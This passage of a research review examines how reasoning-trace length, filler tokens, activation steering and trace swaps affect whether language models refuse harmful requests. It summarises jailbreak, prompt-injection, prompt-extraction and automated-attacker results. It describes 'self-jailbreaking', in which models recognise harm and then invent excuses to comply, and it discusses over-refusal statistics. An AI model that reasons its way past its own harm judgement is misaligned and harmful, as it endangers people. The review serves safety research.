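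Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised the scores of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek V3 rose from 54 to 72 percent on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31 to 61 percent on small systems of equations. On questions that required adding two facts, it rose only from 21 to 24 percent. They also tested a reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, with an empty reasoning trace, and filler raised its score on the equations from 31 to 46 percent.

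In these tasks, the models seem to use the filler to work on the question. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, which fits this explanation because a model can attend only to earlier tokens. Brauer and colleagues then took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's internal states at the filler positions from one question into the other. The dots were identical in both, so only the hidden states changed. With 100 dots, the model gave the answer to the question the states came from 13 percent of the time, and in many more cases that answer moved up the model's ranking.

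The result was different for multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question. The gain remained when the prompt had no worked examples, so it can't have come from extra computation on the question. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention, or that the shift in token positions may have had an effect.

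Still, Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. Brauer and colleagues' measurements suggest why. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in its internal states just before the model wrote it. With dots instead, the values appeared in the order the layers produce them during a single pass, spread over the available positions. The dots seem to have given the model more room for its usual quick calculation, but not the ability to build one step on another.

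### Why filler may not be neutral for refusal

Some filler changes the kind of response a model gives. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6 percent on multiplication without filler. Adding a Fibonacci sequence raised the score by 1.5 points, but adding lists of animals, fruits, colours or NATO alphabet words lowered it to nearly zero. With these lists, the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that some filler shifts the model's "behavioral mode" and that its effects don't come from hidden computation alone.

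In arithmetic, this problem is easy to spot because the response no longer has the required form. In a refusal experiment, it could be mistaken for the effect being tested, because refusing and complying are themselves different modes of response. A list of fruits that pushed a model towards long, helpful answers would raise attack success without changing how well the model understood the request.

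Nearly meaningless text can affect whether a model refuses a request. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested short openings on a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. When the response to an unsafe request began with "Okay", the model gave a harmful response 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent when the same word was set off by punctuation and line breaks. The second opening also made the model more selective, so its refusals resembled those of the versions trained as assistants. Opening with "I'm sorry" made it refuse safe requests too. A model with full safety training may be less sensitive, but given a 42-point difference from formatting, it isn't safe to assume that a row of dots or line breaks has no effect of its own.

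Baherwani and colleagues came closest to testing refusal when they told models to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. With a count from 1 to 100 as filler, Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed the rule in 44.5 percent of the cases where it applied, up from 33.5 percent, and its multiplication stayed as accurate. Qwen3-235B went from never obeying to obeying 98.8 percent of the time, but its multiplication on the remaining problems became much worse. Extra tokens can therefore help a model apply a rule for withholding an answer, at least when the rule is about arithmetic.

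Literature searches found no published study that measures refusal with filler tokens in place of a reasoning trace. The closest is *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that carry out tasks in software. Before the agent acts, a second model predicts the consequences and returns a warning if the action looks unsafe. Zhao and colleagues replaced these predictions with five kinds of uninformative or false text, including filler and irrelevant material, to see whether the agent used the predictions' content.

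With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, real predictions raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Irrelevant text raised it further, to about 88.6, but the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Predictions with their meaning reversed gave the highest safety score of the three, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7, so the agent may have broken few rules because it did very little. These results are only loosely comparable to reasoning, because the text stood in for another model's feedback. The guardrail could also block actions, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the words on the agent.

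### Swapping one trace for another

A trace swap tests the content of reasoning more directly. The researcher replaces a model's reasoning trace with another and regenerates only the final answer. If the two traces are about equally long, the amount of computation is about the same and only the text differs. The same logic applies to Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that similar opening sentences can lead to opposite outcomes.

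Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, combined a trace swap with steering, which means changing a model's internal state while it runs. They used DeepSeek's 8B model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. To find the refusal direction r, they averaged the model's internal states at the end of harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They then changed each internal state x to x + αr. A negative α pushes the model towards compliance.

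| Steering | Reasoning trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Regenerated under steering | 94% |
| No | Regenerated under steering | 48% |

A second version of the refusal direction, taken from the end of the reasoning trace instead of the end of the instruction, gave 43 percent with the original trace.

The first and last rows give the clearest evidence about content. In both, the model reads a full trace and answers without steering. Replacing the original trace with one written under steering turned 48 of the 100 refusals into compliance. Because the model processed the new trace from scratch, the earlier steering could affect the answer only through the trace's words. In one example, the request is for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. In the original trace, the model dwells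 on the harm this could do, whereas in the steered trace it moves on to choosing a president and a headline.

With steering on, replacing the original trace with the regenerated one raised compliance from 39 to 94 percent. Again the model had a trace in both cases, and the main difference was what the trace said. But turning steering off while keeping the regenerated trace lowered compliance from 94 to 48 percent, so the model's internal state also affects the answer.

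The difference in compliance between 39 percent with the original trace and 70 percent with none is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues take it as evidence that the original reasoning reinforces refusal and partly counteracts the steering. This is plausible because they selected requests that the model refuses, and the traces for such requests will often contain reasons to refuse. But an empty trace removes the extra computation along with the reasons. Perhaps that computation helped the model recover from the steering and the words made no difference. Yang and colleagues did not test filler of the same length under the same steering, which could separate these explanations. Compliance near 39 percent with filler would suggest that the computation was enough to resist the steering, while compliance near 70 percent would suggest that the model needed the words.

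There is some indirect evidence that the words mattered. Jiang and colleagues removed the reasoning trace from the same model without steering it, and compliance with plain harmful requests fell almost to zero. Yang and colleagues also took away the computation that a trace provides, but compliance rose. This difference would make sense if the effect of removing a trace depends on what the trace would have said. Many of the traces in Jiang and colleagues' experiment led to harmful answers, while all of the original traces in Yang and colleagues' led to refusals. However, only Yang and colleagues steered the model, so the comparison is not conclusive.

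Yang and colleagues studied only one small model. With 100 prompts, sampling error alone could shift the middle figures by about 10 points either way. Chance could therefore explain the gap between 39 and 43 percent, but not the gap between 39 and 70. The steered figures also appear to be the best results from a range of layers, which makes small differences between conditions even less informative.

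The judge model misclassified 16 percent of the refusals in a check against 50 human labels, so some responses counted as compliance may have been refusals. Yang and colleagues also did not match the lengths of the original and regenerated traces. They noticed that the original traces emphasised ethical reasons and the steered ones left them out, but they did not test whether deleting those reasons from a trace would make the model comply.

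### What equal-length filler would show

The DeepSeek models comply with more harmful requests as their reasoning traces grow to natural length, which already counts against the idea that more computation makes a model safer. A better test would use a model like GPT-OSS-20B, which in Ri and colleagues' tests refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, as it reasoned for longer.

If GPT-OSS-20B refuses more because it writes out an analysis of the request, replacing its reasoning with meaningless filler of equal length should leave its attack success rate close to the level with no reasoning. Loophole search also gives no reason to expect a fall, because filler contains neither excuses nor objections to them. Under dilution, attack success should rise, because filler, like reasoning, adds text after the harmful request. Only a pure compute account predicts that filler would lower attack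 success and raise over-refusal by as much as the model's own reasoning does.

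## Longer reasoning as better inference of intent

If longer reasoning helps a model infer intent, it should make the model better at identifying the purpose behind disguised requests and at recognizing when a request that sounds dangerous is harmless.

### Where extra length should help

Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a chemist teaches an apprentice, in full detail, how to make a poison. To refuse for the right reason, a model has to do four things:

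1. Separate the instructions from the other material in the prompt. The user wants a story, and the chemist's lesson is part of its content.
2. Recall the relevant rule, which forbids instructions for making poisons.
3. Infer what the request is for. A reader could use the lesson as a recipe, and the story doesn't need that much detail.
4. Apply the rule to an unfamiliar case. The model's safety training may have included direct questions about poisons but no lessons inside stories.

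Longer reasoning should help mainly with inferring the purpose and applying the rule. Both require combining several clues, and a model that writes down one conclusion can build on it. Length should help less with recalling the rule, because a model that never learned a rule can't recover it by thinking longer.

Zaremba and colleagues give a similar list of conditions for safe behaviour. A rule must exist, and the model must be able to parse its context, must know the rule, and must be able to apply it to specific cases, including cases unlike its training data. They think extra reasoning helps only with applying rules, and they compare the model to a judge, who may reach better decisions with more time but can't repair a badly written law. Applying a rule that depends on a request's purpose includes inferring that purpose, though their list doesn't make this a separate condition.

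### Attacks on explicit rules

Zaremba and colleagues asked o1-preview and o1-mini for more reasoning effort, without training either model against the attacks. Most of their tasks had an unambiguous rule. In the simplest, the prompt contained a math problem and an attacker-controlled passage that the model had to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer.

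One attack filled the passage with many examples of the answer the attacker wanted. Longer attacks worked better, but at any attack length, the success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned longer. When the attacker wanted a multiple of the correct answer, success rose before it fell, probably because a model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned long enough.

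These are the clearest results in the study, but they hardly involve intent. The prompt states the rule and marks the text it applies to, so the model only has to follow the rule. The results support the idea that longer reasoning helps a model apply an explicit rule. The evidence on whether it helps a model work out what a user wants comes from harmful requests, where the results were mixed.

The most favourable of these results comes from 60 StrongReject requests combined with 35 known disguises. For each request, Zaremba and colleagues averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the responses, which approximates an attacker who knows which disguises work best. By this measure, the o1 models became safer almost steadily as they reasoned longer. This fits intent inference, because the harmful goal is often still in the disguised text, where a careful reader can find it.

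### Requests that no longer reveal their purpose

Longer reasoning made little difference when an automated attacker could rewrite the harmful requests freely. The attacker, itself a language model, had up to 25 tries and could see how earlier ones had failed. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often began by removing any sign of a harmful purpose. In one case, it turned a question about hiding plans for self-harm into a request for an educational comparison of online privacy tools.

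Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy. The StrongReject grader compared each response with the original harmful question, but the model saw only the rewritten one. An answer about privacy tools is relevant to the original question, so it could count as a successful attack even though OpenAI's policy may allow it. In a summary of the study, OpenAI notes that some of the information these prompts request is not always prohibited.

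This explanation is plausible and fits intent inference, because a model can't recover a purpose that the prompt no longer contains. But Zaremba and colleagues support it with examples and do not report how many of the successful attacks broke the policy. Judges could determine the number by grading every response against the rewritten request. If many responses still broke the policy, longer reasoning would have failed to help even when the prompt still contained a harmful purpose.

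Rewording the requests in the past tense had a similar effect. The attack that relied on many examples succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on the original requests but up to 25 percent of the time on the reworded ones, and longer reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues again concluded that many of the responses were not clear violations. The low success rate on the original requests also left little room for improvement.

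### The blind red-teaming test

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, presented in random order without telling the attackers which level they faced. The attackers targeted the model's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremist content and self-harm until they had 20 successful prompts per level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

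| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

This is better evidence about harmful requests than the automated attack provides, because people judged the violations and the blind design kept the attackers from trying harder at some levels than at others. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the averages would imply a success rate of about 9 percent at the lowest level and 4 percent at the highest. With 20 successes per level, chance could easily shift each average by a fifth, so the differences among the three middle levels mean little.

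The transfer results may exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning. The test at the lowest reasoning level included all 20 prompts that had worked at the highest level, while the test at the highest level included none of them. If a prompt must be stronger to work at the highest level, this difference explains part of the fall from 36 to 19 percent.

Within most levels, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5 percent of traces than in traces of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. But this comparison has the selection problem, since the prompts that produce very long traces may be harder. The comparison therefore doesn't contradict the finding that asking for more reasoning made the model safer on average.

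### Explicit instructions in open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated parts of this work on 12 open models. They used budget forcing to set the trace length between 100 and 16,000 tokens and measured three kinds of robustness in the final answers:

- Resistance to injected instructions generally improved with length. Each of 500 prompts combined a task with a passage of data that contained an unrelated instruction. The share of these instructions that the model QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 percent.
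- Resistance to prompt extraction also improved in most models. On 570 attempts to obtain a secret from the model's instructions, QwQ-32B's success in protecting it rose from about 60 to 80 percent.
- Refusal of 450 harmful requests in 45 categories stayed nearly flat. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent at every length.

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvements to the explicit instructions in their prompts, such as the rule in the injection prompts against following any instructions in the data. They argue that a longer trace gives the model more opportunity to notice such a rule and follow it. This agrees with Zaremba and colleagues' results on unambiguous tasks, but Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. They added guidance to the injection and extraction prompts but not to the harmful requests, so the type of task and the presence of instructions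 changed together. Separating the two effects would require testing injection prompts without the guidance and harmful requests with a written policy, and Wu and colleagues report neither test.

They suggest that refusal stayed flat because harmful requests are ambiguous, but one of their examples is a request for simple steps to rob a bank, which has an obvious purpose. Under the intent-inference explanation, refusal could instead stay flat because longer reasoning reveals nothing more about intent when a request states its purpose openly. The average could also be flat because refusal rose on some requests and fell on others. The result may not generalise, because two of the same DeepSeek models gained about 26 and 30 points on plain StrongReject requests when Jiang and colleagues prolonged their traces.

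Explicit instructions don't help if the model misreads the input. McDonald, Lei and colleagues tested this in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) with models that read images. They altered an image's pixels to make the model repeat a particular sentence, and told the model to ignore any text in the image. They scored resistance by how unlikely the model was to produce the attacker's sentence, with higher scores meaning more resistance. After 100 attack steps, the instruction raised resistance from 13.5 to 21.2 in a model with extensive training on altered images, but lowered it from 6.4 to 2.9 in a model with no such training.

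In one reasoning model, longer reasoning added little robustness until McDonald and colleagues retrained the component that processes images. Given an altered picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning trace. The original model mentioned the snout four times, wrote that it was absent and gave the wrong answer. McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Altered pixels differ from disguised requests, but the same limit may apply to text. If so, longer reasoning would extend a rule only to cases that the model can already read correctly.

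### Discrimination and caution

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at telling them from harmless ones (better discrimination), in which case attack success and over-refusal can both fall. It can also refuse more of everything (greater caution), which lowers attack success but raises over-refusal. The intent-inference explanation predicts better discrimination.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the over-refusal rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the standard formulas

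d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means greater readiness to refuse.

Results for Qwen3-1.7B show why the distinction matters. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training the model to reason about safety. STAR uses selected examples of safety reasoning, Intent-Aware teaches the model to infer the user's intent, and RAPO, the paper's own method, rewards safety reasoning that suits the complexity of the request. In the table, attack success is measured on WildJailbreak, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model did not answer. The last two columns are calculated from these rates using the formulas.

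| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 70.9% | 2.4% | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| STAR | 21.8% | 26.0% | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| Intent-Aware | 22.3% | 3.6% | 2.56 | 0.52 |
| RAPO | 15.8% | 8.8% | 2.36 | 0.18 |

STAR and Intent-Aware have almost the same attack success rate, but STAR made the model more cautious without changing d′, whereas Intent-Aware improved its discrimination. The values of d′ are approximate because the harmful and harmless requests come from different tests. The table also doesn't show that training on intent works better in general. In Qwen3-8B, attack success was still 56.1 percent with Intent-Aware, and d′ was about 1.3, compared with 2.1 for both STAR and the original model.

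Changes in instructions mostly affect caution. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, at three levels of clarity. Going from vague instructions to explicit ones with a default action for uncertain cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, but d′ did not change significantly (2.36 to 2.41). They tested three of the models, all leading closed ones, on at most 30 requests each. They also did not vary reasoning length, so longer reasoning might still help a model use a clear instruction to discriminate better.

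Training can also change only how cautious a model is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a method that moved the threshold at which four models decide to act, with no significant change in their ability to recognise when action was appropriate. Anthropic reports a possible example. On cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones.

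Neither Zaremba and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues, who supply the main evidence for intent inference, reported over-refusal rates at different trace lengths. More reasoning generally made an o1 model more accurate on both altered and unaltered images. Caution can't explain that improvement, because any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, but labelling an image is not a decision about whether to help someone. Where researchers have measured both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, the results count against intent inference. Turning thinking on did not make any of Ri and colleagues' four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and inserted safety text typically reduced one error while increasing the other.

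### Safety reasoning in refusals

How a model uses its trace might matter more than the trace's length. Wei and colleagues split the traces of Qwen3-1.7B into sentences, classified each sentence as related to safety or not, and compared the traces of refusals with those of successful attacks. They used plain and disguised requests from SorryBench, which Wu and colleagues also used, and requests at three levels of complexity from StrataSword.

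| Prompts | Average trace length | Safety share, successful attacks | Safety share, refusals | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, plain | 596 tokens | 17.6% | 36.8% | 34% |
| SorryBench, disguised | 743 tokens | 15.7% | 27.9% | 50% |
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 tokens | 27.2% | 55.1% | 9% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 tokens | 18.7% | 41.9% | 36% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 tokens | 6.4% | 24.8% | 58% |

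In every row, safety reasoning made up a larger share of the trace when the model refused. Wei and colleagues conclude that models need more safety reasoning to resist more complex attacks. However, the correlation can't establish that safety reasoning causes refusal, partly because the outcome affects the share. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens about safety in each of two traces. If it refuses, it may stop after 250 tokens, for a share of 40 percent. If it complies, it may write another 400 tokens to plan the answer, which lowers the share to about 15 percent.

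An earlier disposition could also produce both the reasoning and the outcome, as in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of traces and answers. The prompts differ within each row too, a problem that Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided by resampling traces for a single prompt. To test safety reasoning itself, researchers would have to add or remove it while keeping the prompt and trace length fixed.

Wei and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They represent a prompt as the average of one harmful concept and k harmless ones,

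x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ)/(k + 1),

and a trace as a series of concepts, some of which carry a safety judgement. They prove that the number of safety judgements needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to k. Roughly, when more harmless material surrounds the harmful part, the model needs more judgements to outweigh it. But this proof assumes that safety judgements in the trace add up to a refusal, so it can't serve as evidence that they do.

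Their training experiment tests this more directly. RAPO first teaches the model to open its trace with safety reasoning, then rewards it both for an adequate amount of that reasoning and for a suitable final answer. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 36.1 percent after the first stage. It fell to 34.4 percent with only the reasoning reward, 22.3 percent with only the answer reward, and 15.8 percent with both. More suitable safety reasoning did little by itself in this model, though it seems to have helped once training also rewarded the final answer.

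### Experiments that change the intent

A direct test of intent inference must change the purpose of a request while keeping the task the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides 115 sets of prompts that do this. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. Across 20 models, paraphrasing alone changed whether the response was safe in about 25 percent of the sets. Models could therefore get better at inferring the same purpose from different wordings, with or without more reasoning.

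Better inference of intent would not prevent every unsafe answer. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model what kind of response would be appropriate. If it chose an unrestricted answer, they counted a failure to detect the risk. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, they counted a failure to act on a risk it could recognise. Both failures were common, and GPT-5.4 more often failed to act. Longer reasoning about intent should mainly reduce failures of detection. The method probably undercounts those failures, because the question itself may have prompted the models to consider risks they had overlooked.

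Other work treats recognising a harmful request and refusing it as separate steps inside the model. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a model's internal state at layer 16 distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946, but running or skipping a single later layer could still turn a refusal into a harmful answer. If a model already recognises the danger while it processes the prompt, a longer reasoning trace adds less to that recognition.

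A model's estimate of the user's intent appears to affect whether it refuses. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that shifting this internal estimate from adversarial towards benign cut refusals from 98 to 62 percent, although the harmful request stayed the same. Random changes of equal size had a much weaker effect, as did changing the model's estimate of the user's gender. The experiment leaves open whether longer reasoning makes the estimate of intent more accurate.

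Evidence from related tasks gives some reason to doubt that longer reasoning helps models infer intent. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. More reasoning effort did not significantly change performance on two sets of questions, and slow thinking hurt performance on more complex questions. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes models read "some" and "or" literally, whereas people usually take "some" to imply "not all". A request's purpose often depends on what its wording implies, so a more literal reading could make the purpose harder to infer.

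### When the request states its purpose

Literature searches found no experiment that varies both the stated intent of a request and the length of the reasoning trace. Such an experiment could distinguish intent inference from its rivals. If longer reasoning helps the model infer intent, it should improve d′ most when the purpose of a request is hidden but the wording contains clues to it. Extra length should help little when the wording contains no clues, as in many of Zaremba and colleagues' rewritten requests, or when the user states the purpose outright and the model no longer has to infer it.

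Existing comparisons of plain and disguised requests don't show this pattern. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, prolonging the trace helped more on StrongReject's plain requests than on WildJailbreak's disguised ones for every model except the smallest. This is only weak evidence against intent inference, because the two sets of requests differ in many ways besides disguise.

A cleaner test would use the same tasks throughout and add a sentence to half of the prompts stating the user's purpose. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses a similar contrast in conversations, where some users explain a harmless purpose after a refusal and others only push back or rephrase. The test would need requests that models still get wrong fairly often when the purpose is explicit. If a model already refused every openly malicious request, the length effect would disappear only because there was no room for improvement.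 With suitable requests, if longer reasoning works by improving intent inference, stating the purpose should shrink the length effect on both attack success and over-refusal.

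## Longer reasoning as a search for reasons to comply

A model that reasons about why someone is asking can also invent a harmless purpose that the prompt never mentions. Under the loophole search explanation, the model recognises that a request is harmful, assumes something about the user or situation that would make it acceptable, and answers on that basis.

Yong and Bach (ICLR 2026) call this self-jailbreaking because the model supplies the excuse an attacker would otherwise have to write. In one example, a user asks how to make a pipe bomb deadlier. The model writes that pipe bombs are illegal and extremely dangerous, concludes that the question is probably hypothetical or for a story, and answers it. In other traces, models cite possible benefits of complying or speculate about legal exceptions.

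### Self-jailbreaking after reasoning training

Yong and Bach tested nine open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that developers had trained to reason on material such as mathematics and code. The attack success rate on the 313 StrongReject requests was below 5 percent for the original models and between 60 and 95 percent for the reasoning versions. GPT-5 found at least one sentence justifying compliance in the traces of 20 to 60 percent of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Its verdicts on whole traces had precision and recall of about 93 percent when checked against human labels for 250 traces.

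The judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and any answer above 1 counted as harmful, even a mostly unhelpful one with a single useful detail. This strict standard can't explain the difference in attack success rates between the original and reasoning models, because it applied to both.

The reasoning models could still identify the requests as harmful. In more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model wrote in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked reasoning models to label the StrongReject prompts as safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 percent of the time. But the first figure partly follows from GPT-5's instructions, which defined a justification as something a model writes when it clearly understands the harm. The labelling test used only harmful prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 percent.

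Self-jailbreaking also leaves many failures unexplained, as Yong and Bach acknowledge, since 40 to 80 percent of the successful attacks had no justification in the trace. It explains at most part of why Jiang and colleagues' models became so much safer without a trace, although Yong and Bach suggest that it explains the change. If 60 percent of the 7B model's failures on StrongReject depended on a justification, preventing those failures would lower attack success only from about 64 to 25 percent, whereas an empty trace cut it almost to zero.

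Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, report a much higher share because they define the failure more broadly. Using 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, they counted cases in which a model recognised the risk, overrode that judgement and gave an unsafe answer. Such cases made up 93.7 percent of DeepSeek-R1's failures. In 57 percent of these cases, R1 decided that adding a warning would be enough, and in only 41 percent did it reinterpret the user's purpose as harmless. Benign reinterpretation therefore accounts for about 38 percent of all R1's failures, which is within Yong and Bach's range. A model can decide to warn but answer in a single sentence and without any false belief about the user, so it is less clear why a longer trace would make this more common.

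### Regenerating the justifying sentence

Yong and Bach tested whether justifications have any effect by comparing them with alternative sentences at the same point in the trace. They used 102 hand-labelled cases from s1.1-7B, a Qwen model trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning. When the model wrote a justifying sentence, they stopped it, kept the earlier text the same, and regenerated the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as a justification.

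They measured the effect along two directions in the model's internal activations. One separates complying from refusing, and the other separates treating a request as harmful from treating it as harmless. The table gives the average change in each score from before the sentence to after it.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original justification | 3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
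| Regenerated sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |

The justification thus moved the model's internal state towards compliance, and an alternative sentence did not. Because the preceding text was identical, a difference between prompts can't explain the result. However, the scores measure internal activations, not final answers. A model could move towards compliance and still refuse, or it could write another justification a few sentences after the first was removed.

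Yong and Bach did measure answers in a steering test, where they pushed the model's activations towards perceiving harm immediately after a justification. Without steering, about 90 percent of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. Refusals became more common as the steering grew stronger. In one case, the model had excused a request for a white supremacist website by supposing that the user was curious or writing a story. After steering, it wrote that the user might be planning something illegal, and refused.

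This shows that perceived harmfulness affects the answer, but not that the justification had lowered it. Testing that would require a comparison with traces that contain no justification, since the same intervention might restore refusal there too. Yong and Bach also appended justifying sentences to StrongReject prompts and found that these could get past the safeguards of the original Qwen model and of models from other families. Such sentences can therefore change what a model does, but in a prompt they look like information from the user, whereas in a trace they are the model's own guesses.

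A model can justify complying in its reasoning and still give a safe answer. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 safety-reasoning examples added to its training data, and attack success on StrongReject fell from 80.2 to 4.9 percent. About 37 percent of the retrained model's safe outputs still had a justification in the trace. For example, when asked how to write a computer virus, the model proposed explaining the subject in a historical context, then concluded that it should refuse even a curious user. The retrained model was less likely to comply in general, so the justifications had less effect.

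Yong and Bach fixed thinking at 500 tokens in their safety evaluation, so they did not test the effect of length. They show that models write justifications and that these justifications change the models' internal state, but not that longer traces produce more justifications or that attack success rises as a result.

### Compliance before the first excuse

There is evidence that the disposition to comply precedes the reasoning. Yong and Bach measured s1.1-7B's compliance score at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The score was strongly positive, while the original Qwen model's was strongly negative. Reasoning training had already changed the model's disposition, and the excuses may partly result from that change.

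In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) place the failure at the first word of the reasoning trace. They compared DeepSeek's small reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. While the models read a harmful prompt, the refusal signals in each pair were fairly similar. The reasoning model's signal then dropped sharply at the first generated token. That token was usually a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even in responses that ended in refusal.

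Making the model start its reasoning with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", reduced attack success on StrongReject from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the 8B model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in the 7B model, both of which Yong and Bach also tested. A justification that comes later in the trace can't have caused the drop in the signal, but it could still be a step between that drop and the harmful answer. A trace that opens with "Safety" may contain fewer such justifications. The size of the drop in the signal is also a poor guide to compliance, because the 7B model complied more often than the 8B model even though its drop, relative to its ordinary counterpart, was much smaller.

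### A chance model of length

A simple model connects justifications to trace length. Suppose each sentence has the same probability h of being the first justification, given that none has appeared so far. The probability that one sentence passes without a justification is 1 − h, and the probability that L sentences do is (1 − h) multiplied by itself L times. The probability of at least one justification is therefore

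P(L) = 1 − (1 − h)ᴸ.

With h = 0.02, this gives 33 percent after 20 sentences and 87 percent after 100. A rate of this size is plausible for Yong and Bach's models. Their 250 hand-labelled traces contained nearly 8,300 sentences, or about 33 per trace. If the 102 cases in the regeneration test came from this set, 41 percent of the traces contained a justification, which implies that h is about 0.016.

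Wu and colleagues made the same argument about traces that an attacker can read. If every token carries some minimum risk of revealing a secret or unsafe text, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as the trace grows. A single unsafe token there is a failure that later text can't undo. But an excuse to comply causes harm only if it affects the final answer, and the model may reject it first.

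Allowing for second thoughts changes the prediction. Suppose that a model that intends to refuse switches to complying with probability h at each sentence, and a model that intends to comply switches back with probability g. If it starts out intending to refuse, the probability that it intends to comply after L sentences is

C(L) = [h/(h + g)] × [1 − (1 − h − g)ᴸ].

| Sentences | At least one justification, h = 0.02 | Intends to comply, h = 0.02, g = 0.03 |
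|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 37% |
| 100 | 87% | 40% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 40% |

If the model can have second thoughts, longer reasoning stops increasing compliance after about 50 sentences, even though the model keeps producing excuses. Wu and colleagues' results partly resemble this. On harmful requests, the share of traces free of unsafe material fell by 20 to 40 percent as traces got longer, while refusal in the final answers stayed nearly flat. But their shortest limit was 100 tokens, or about seven sentences at the roughly 15 tokens per sentence in Yong and Bach's traces. With or without second thoughts, the search explanation predicts that compliance will rise considerably beyond that length, and in Wu and colleagues' results it did not.

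The evidence that outcomes settle early is another problem for a constant rate. With h = 0.02 and 100 sentences, 54 of the 87 percentage points come after the first fifth of the trace, by which point Ri and colleagues found that repeated answers mostly agreed. Counting changes of stance tests the constant-rate model more directly, because an excuse that overturns a refusal should appear as a change of stance. The four models they studied averaged only 0.09 to 0.19 changes per trace that significantly affected the answer. These averages include changes towards refusal and changes on harmless prompts, so such excuses could have decided the outcome in at most 9 to 19 percent of traces. The count misses excuses in traces that never leaned towards refusal.

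Changes of stance also come in clusters, which the formula doesn't allow for. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 per trace. If they occurred independently, about 70 percent of its traces would contain at least one, but no more than 34 percent did in any of the four models. Justifications may cluster too. Yong and Bach marked five in the 26-sentence trace about the white supremacist website. When a few traces contain many of the justifications, an estimate based on the average rate per sentence overstates how many traces contain any.

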